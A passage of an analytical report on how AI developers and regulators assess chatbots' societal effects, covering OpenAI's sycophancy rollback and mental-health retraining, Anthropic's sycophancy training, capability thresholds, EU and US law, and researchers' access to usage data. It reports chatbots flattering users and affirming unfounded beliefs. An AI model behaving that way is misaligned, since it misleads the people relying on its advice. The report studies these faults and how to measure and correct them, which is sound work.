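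OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch review and said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts could now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

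These changes address the faults OpenAI found. But OpenAI did not say who can use the new power to block a launch, or how strong testers' concerns must be to justify doing so. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, though it would still miss harm to people who remain happy with bad advice.

### New tests for users in distress

After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes failed people in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations as an area to improve. It changed both the model and the product, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send some conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, because such models followed safety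 guidelines more consistently in tests.

On 3 October, OpenAI launched a retrained version of ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI also edited the Model Spec to make clear that the model should support people's real-world relationships and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

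The first two results columns show how often a grader judged that the model behaved as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult conversations. The third shows how many fewer undesired answers clinicians found in the model's responses than in GPT-4o's.

| Subject | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
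| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

In the mental health test, the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the grader did. The failure rate measured by the grader fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August GPT-5 in mental health emergencies, so their figure might have been expected to be larger. The two sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty. Another likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the same written descriptions of good behaviour to train the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' judgments were also imperfect, since they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

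Retraining can fix one behaviour and damage another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows little sign of such damage. Scores for refusing harassment and help with illegal activity rose, and the score for extremism fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%.

OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory responses in real use fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. This estimate covers only the model's responses, so it doesn't show whether more people phoned a friend or saw a doctor.

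The most lasting change was to pre-launch evaluation. OpenAI already tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. In these tests, a grader checks whether the model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The company did not announce a pass mark, so a later model could score worse and still launch.

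### From usage analysis to training at Anthropic

Anthropic says its analysis of real conversations led to a change in training. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only one per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of these the user asked for personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, but relationships came up much more often and produced the most sycophantic conversations overall, so Anthropic concentrated on them.

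The researchers found that people disagreed with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they disagreed. Some criticised its first answer, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic built artificial conversations around these patterns. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution.

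To test the result, Anthropic used conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation as if the new model had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent within a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

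Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, since many other things changed between the two models. It could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without. The halved rate was measured on conversations chosen because they had already gone wrong, so repeating the original usage analysis with Opus 4.7 would better show what ordinary users receive.

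Usage analysis has changed Anthropic's safeguards too. Field (2025), in *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, reports that Anthropic stepped up detection of coordinated misuse after discovering a spam network that its classifiers had missed. Miles McCain, who built the analysis tool, told Field that the tool had since become an important part of safety monitoring. This change has no before-and-after figures, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than the sycophancy test.

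### Capability thresholds and stopping rules

For catastrophic risks, developers say in advance what they will do if a model becomes too capable. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "high" capability level needs adequate safeguards before launch. A model that reaches the "critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

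OpenAI had to apply the second rule in August 2026. After testing an upcoming model called Astra for a few days, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused advanced training and introduced tighter controls that added about 20% to computing needs during development.

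Even these thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, says certain test scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an outside review, urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one.

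Societal effects usually have no threshold of either kind. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts election interference and influence operations as systemic risks, under harmful manipulation. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to rely on monitoring after launch. The Preparedness Framework had a threshold for persuasion until OpenAI dropped the category. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the critical level described content able to persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own interests.

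| Developer and risk | Stated trigger | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cyberattacks and biological weapons | High or critical capability | Safeguards before launch, or during development |
| OpenAI: harmful manipulation | None | Monitoring after launch |
| OpenAI: sycophancy and similar faults | Indirect measurements or testers' judgement | Can block a launch |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | Exploratory capability level, without a published score | Approved safety case before general release |
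| Anthropic: biological weapons and automated research | Capability thresholds | Required safeguards |
| Anthropic: discrimination and election integrity | None in its main safety policy | Study and assessment |

Google DeepMind is the clearest exception, though only for manipulation. Anthropic's separate compliance framework also covers manipulation and uses a tiered system to evaluate capabilities. For other harms as well, Anthropic's Safeguards team considers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects and effects on individual autonomy, but the company says this is not "a formal grading system".

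The gap exists partly because of how developers define severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the example of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Slightly worse advice to a hundred million people might do more harm in total, but it would not be a single incident.

Developers can also argue that any number they chose for a societal effect would be arbitrary. That is true of effects like trust in elections, which no company can measure before launch or attribute to one model afterwards, but it is less true of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's sample contained about 4,500 conversations about relationships. With two samples of that size, chance would usually move the difference between two models' sycophancy rates by less than two percentage points. Anthropic could therefore promise to restore the old model if the rate rose by five points,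 and it would have enough data to detect such a rise, provided that the same classifier judged both models and their users were similar.

Under such a rule, a company would sometimes withdraw a model that was better in other ways. It could allow for this by requiring a review instead of an automatic rollback. The advantage of setting the figure beforehand is that staff would not be deciding what counts as serious after announcing the launch.

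### The independence of internal teams

In December 2025, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. Field found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors. The team mostly chose its own projects but needed the company's approval to publish. Its leader, Deep Ganguli, met the chief science officer every month but did not speak regularly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most members wanted Anthropic to use their research more to improve its models and products.

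The team works under commercial and political pressure. Anthropic's valuation had risen from $183 billion to around $350 billion, and the company was trying to limit its conflict with the Trump administration. Field suggests that an especially unwelcome report could damage the company's commercial or political position.

Ganguli told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the company's leaders, and that his team would "tell the truth" about what it found. Anthropic's press officers were present at the staff interviews, so the publication record is better evidence of the team's freedom. Anthropic has published two unflattering findings, the failures of its own classifiers and the 25% sycophancy rate, but it could fix both faults and take credit for doing so. A finding that many people would be better off using Claude less would be a harder test.

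The team now belongs to the Anthropic Institute, whose head, Jack Clark, said he had "no concerns" about research funding, according to The Decoder. Anthropic expects the Institute to influence what data the company shares and how it releases technology.

Some people who worry about AI's effects have concluded they can do more from outside the leading companies. According to Field, many have left for policy groups and non-profits. Many members of Ganguli's team believe they can guide the technology better from inside, and Ganguli values access to usage data he could not otherwise study.

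A company can also dissolve an internal team whenever it wants. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and divided the work among other groups. This came before a planned stock market listing and five months after OpenAI hired the team's leader from Anthropic. The team tested whether models could help with biological and cyber attacks, not how they affect society. Moving its members closer to the people who build models could give them more influence over design, but could also make it harder for them to object to a launch.

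The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group's recommendations binding, although its members would still be OpenAI employees. The change would do little about most societal effects, because the group oversees the Preparedness Framework and might never review a decision like the one to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o.

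## Disclosure, legal duties and outside checks

Outsiders who want to check a company's internal assessments usually have to start with what the company publishes. To measure how much developers publish, Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly third-party papers and leaderboards. They scored both sets on seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, that Solaiman and colleagues had proposed for base systems.

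### How much developers report

The scores run from 0 to 3 and measure detail. For bias, the scale works roughly like this:

| Score | What the source contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | No mention of bias |
| 1 | A vague mention | A statement that the company checks for bias |
| 2 | A result, with little about the method | A percentage on a named bias test |
| 3 | Enough detail to interpret the result | The percentage, with the prompts, settings and scoring rules |

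Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The two averages probably measure slightly different things, because developers get a zero for every subject they omit, while the outside figure presumably leaves out subjects that a study never set out to cover. If those subjects counted as zeros, an outside paper that scored 3 for bias and covered none of the other six subjects would average only 0.43. The gap therefore shows that developers write little about most subjects, and that outsiders who study one of them usually describe their work well. Outsiders mostly tested popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, so their higher average doesn't mean they covered every model.

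Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, ahead of DeepSeek (0.77), OpenAI (0.74), Anthropic (0.51) and the Chinese developer Z.ai (0.29). Meta's score of 2.75 for reporting environmental costs raised its average considerably.

Reporting has become less thorough over time. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 1.25, and the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.28, although the average recovered to 0.66 in the next quarter. New developers entering the sample could explain some of this decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey.

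Ten interviews with people who develop models suggest why companies report more on some social impacts than others. One interviewee said that in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass the company. These explanations fit the environmental scores particularly well, since developers used to publish environmental figures and evidently knew how to produce them. A lack of good methods also limits reporting on privacy and the working conditions of data labellers.

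The survey did not assess the quality of tests, so a badly designed test can score 3 if the developer describes it fully. It also left out effects on people and society, so Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude did not count towards the company's score. The researchers finished collecting sources in October 2025, so the survey does not cover models released in 2026.

### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

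Developers gave legal requirements as one of their main reasons for reporting social impacts, and an EU law could now give them a legal reason to report effects on elections. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before adding any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) quote the part of the Act on "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".

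On 31 August 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules by designating it a very large search engine. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, so they did not yet apply in early December. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone, and fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

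It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about which of them to vote for may not be. A chatbot would have more opportunity to persuade in the second case.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the assessment could include ChatGPT's chat function, because the Act requires companies to assess a service's "related systems". There is a precedent for a narrower reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. But search and chat are harder to separate in ChatGPT. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation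 Is the Hard Part*, explains that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. An assessment limited to search could therefore cover one reply in a conversation and skip the next.

The Act also requires very large services with recommender systems to offer an option that does not use profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling. That would matter for elections because memory slightly moved ChatGPT's answers towards users' own parties in the 2026 audit. Switching memory off might satisfy the rule, but the model will still use whatever people reveal about their politics within a conversation.

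These duties may achieve less than intended. OpenAI will write its own risk assessment and choose the auditors who check it every year. Social media and search companies have been under the same rules for longer, and Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in their November 2025 reports on elections and civic discourse. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reached a similarly sobering conclusion after elections in Romania, Germany and Poland.

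### Manipulation in the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models regardless of which products use them. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

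The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines the last as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions damage to democratic processes as a possible result.

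For each of the four risks, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may use other criteria only for risks outside the list. These rules seem to conflict with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no tiers for manipulation, and with Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold, which has no published score. The Commission's AI Office has good reason to ask for the tiers, although the companies may have given it more detail than they have published, and the code is not the only legal way to comply.

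The definition also leaves out unintended effects. It doesn't cover a chatbot that gives voters an old registration deadline or one that agrees with a lonely user about everything, because neither has a strategy. Signatories must consider democratic processes and public mental health when they list further risks, but they decide whether either one qualifies. According to The Next Web, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance focuses more on existential threats than on people's fundamental rights. Enforcement began in August 2026 with questions to AI companies about their security procedures.

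### What California and New York leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly covers catastrophic risks. Its definition of these, similar to the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, requires a single deadly or very costly incident. A chatbot telling every Spanish-speaking voter in the state the wrong deadline would not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state requires a developer to assess its models' effects on elections, public debate or users' emotional dependence, and neither gives researchers a right to usage data. The federal order on "woke AI" covers political slant, but only in models that federal agencies buy.

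There is a case for keeping such laws narrow. Regulators can count deaths more easily than lost trust, and a government that judged a chatbot's effect on public debate could use that power against speech it disliked. Requiring developers to publish their tests and methods would carry less of this risk than requiring them to achieve a particular result.

### Anthropic's 2026 research pilot

Outside researchers still mostly need a company's permission to study its usage data. Anthropic (2026) ran a pilot in which three groups each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A Stanford University laboratory studied how people work with Claude, and one at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time programmers save with Claude Code.

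Anthropic selected researchers it already knew, who had expertise it lacked and whom it trusted to tolerate a pilot's flaws. The groups chose their own questions. Anthropic's staff helped phrase them for Anthropic Insights, and its lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed the final versions. As in Anthropic's own studies, the researchers saw only totals and group descriptions.

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no say over the conclusions, and the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed it. Anthropic asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its system.

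Anthropic also decided which results the groups could see. It withheld all the results for one Oxford question. Of the other descriptions, it reports removing or editing 1.9% for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. The Stanford changes affected 4.3% of the conversations, or roughly 10,000. Anthropic says it shared most of what the studies revealed about misuse and cut only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a reason for each change, but they could not check these reasons against the original text.

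The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted what Claude wrote. Misunderstandings were common but often useful, because they made people clarify what they wanted.

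These results suggest that people don't use chatbots mainly for trivial tasks. But a Claude model judged what counted as consequential, and a generous definition would raise the share.

Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic published the data in August. The Oxford researchers found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may have made users more positive, or friendly users may have received warmer answers. METR found that newer models seemed to save programmers more time. It compared how long tasks had taken with Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without AI. The guesses correlated with real completion times from an earlier study, but they could still be consistently too high, which would make every model appear to save more time than it did.

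None of the three groups asked about elections or political opinions. But the pilot's results were published online, so researchers other than Anthropic's partners can use them too.

### Three years of Reddit posts

Researchers can do a lot without a company's help. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into 128 recurring topics, and the researchers kept 86. An AI model then labelled each post so they could track how common each topic was each day.

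The researchers tested whether new models changed what people wrote about by drawing a trend line for each topic that could bend only on the dates of 12 major releases. They redrew the lines on 100 random resamples of the posts and counted a bend only if it appeared in at least half. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the flattering update it later withdrew.

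Dai and colleagues also built a warning system, PuLSE, to catch such changes as they happen. A researcher who runs an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. PuLSE uses tests designed for constant checking, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. For example, if the limit is 5% and the system follows ten topics, each topic can have a limit of 0.5%. When the researchers ran PuLSE on the old posts, it detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024.

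This is good evidence that a public warning was available, but weaker evidence that anyone would have acted on it, because the researchers designed the system after they knew what had happened. They do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT's memory only a month earlier, and users may have grown attached to a chatbot that remembered them.

Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and they post about what seems worth posting. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT to write code had become ordinary. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of use, though it may be a better measure of how strongly people feel. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints about it involved emotional engagement, while Chatterji and colleagues had found that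 only about 2% of ChatGPT messages did. A developer that looked only at the 2% figure could easily underestimate how upset some users would be to lose the old model. But people who have lost a companion are more likely to complain than people who have lost help with a spreadsheet, so the share of complaints can't be taken as the share of users who suffered.

### Donated conversations and test accounts

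Some researchers ask people to donate their chat histories. Dai and colleagues cite two such studies. Chowdhury and Garimella also found that emotional use grew over time, and Moore and colleagues looked for psychosis-like effects. Donations let researchers read whole conversations and ask the donors what happened next, which neither Reddit posts nor Anthropic's pilot allowed. But people may refuse to donate, or may delete the conversations that matter most.

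In audits through test accounts, by contrast, researchers write the questions, as in most of the election studies. This lets them compare companies fairly and repeat the test after an update, but they don't learn what real users ask. The audit that sent questions through 160 volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts combined the two approaches.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company usage data | Large samples of real use | The company controls access and what researchers see |
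| Public posts | Anyone can follow them for years | People post about what is new or upsetting |
| Donated conversations | Full text, and donors can answer questions | Few donors, who choose what to share |
| Test accounts | The same questions for every model | Usually no history and no real user |

A result is more convincing when methods with different weaknesses agree on it. The rise in emotional use appears in both the Reddit posts and the donated conversations, so Reddit's unusual membership probably doesn't explain it.

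### Mandatory access to data

If researchers had a legal right to data, companies might no longer choose who examines them. The Digital Services Act will create a limited right of this kind for ChatGPT from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks in the EU or to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Google's data could help settle what Pew's study of browsing left open.

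Researchers without that approval will have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That may be very little, because most conversations are private. Advertising could be an exception. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 European markets in August 2026, and it must publish an archive of them. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include the hints advertisers give about which conversations their ads should appear beside. Readers could then see whether a company had asked to reach people describing health symptoms. OpenAI may argue that the law does not require it to publish these hints.

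Privacy is the best argument against broad access. It is persuasive for the text of conversations, which even Anthropic's partners never saw, but much weaker for totals. The privacy tests of Anthropic Insights suggest that its strength for group descriptions is between the two. A sensible rule would let researchers set the questions and have the company run the analysis on its own servers, as in the pilot, but a regulator would decide who qualifies.

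Cost is an obstacle, mainly because of the staff time involved. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, the computing for 250,000 conversations would cost only about $122. But in the pilot, Anthropic's employees reviewed every group description by hand, and the three partnerships ran from February until at least August. Anthropic calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and has not decided how far it can expand it. A large company can afford more reviewers, but the same duty could be too much for a small developer, which is a reason to keep a size threshold like the EU's.

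Companies have a legitimate security reason to withhold some findings, since a published description of how users evade safeguards could teach others to do it. Companies could also use that reason to hide how often the safeguards fail. An outside reviewer who saw everything the company removed, and published only how much of it was justified, would reduce that problem with few drawbacks. The amount removed from ordinary research is small, less than 5% of conversations in each of the pilot's studies.

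### Safe harbours for researchers

Research through test accounts also carries legal risk. To find out whether a model will write fake polling-place notices, a researcher has to ask for them, which breaks the usage policy and could get the account banned. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who do such testing in good faith. Reuel and colleagues recommend similar protection for developers that disclose unflattering results, to reduce the legal and reputational harm they face for being honest.

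The EU code already gives outside evaluators some protection. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against them for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or threaten anyone with their findings. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the access is for studying systemic risks, so a student who tests a chatbot's voting advice may have no protection.

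Conditions like the EU's largely answer the usual objection that a propagandist could claim to be a researcher, because a tester doesn't need to publish fake notices or run a thousand accounts. Companies could also let researchers register their accounts beforehand, but they could then treat those accounts differently, so some unregistered testing would still need protection.
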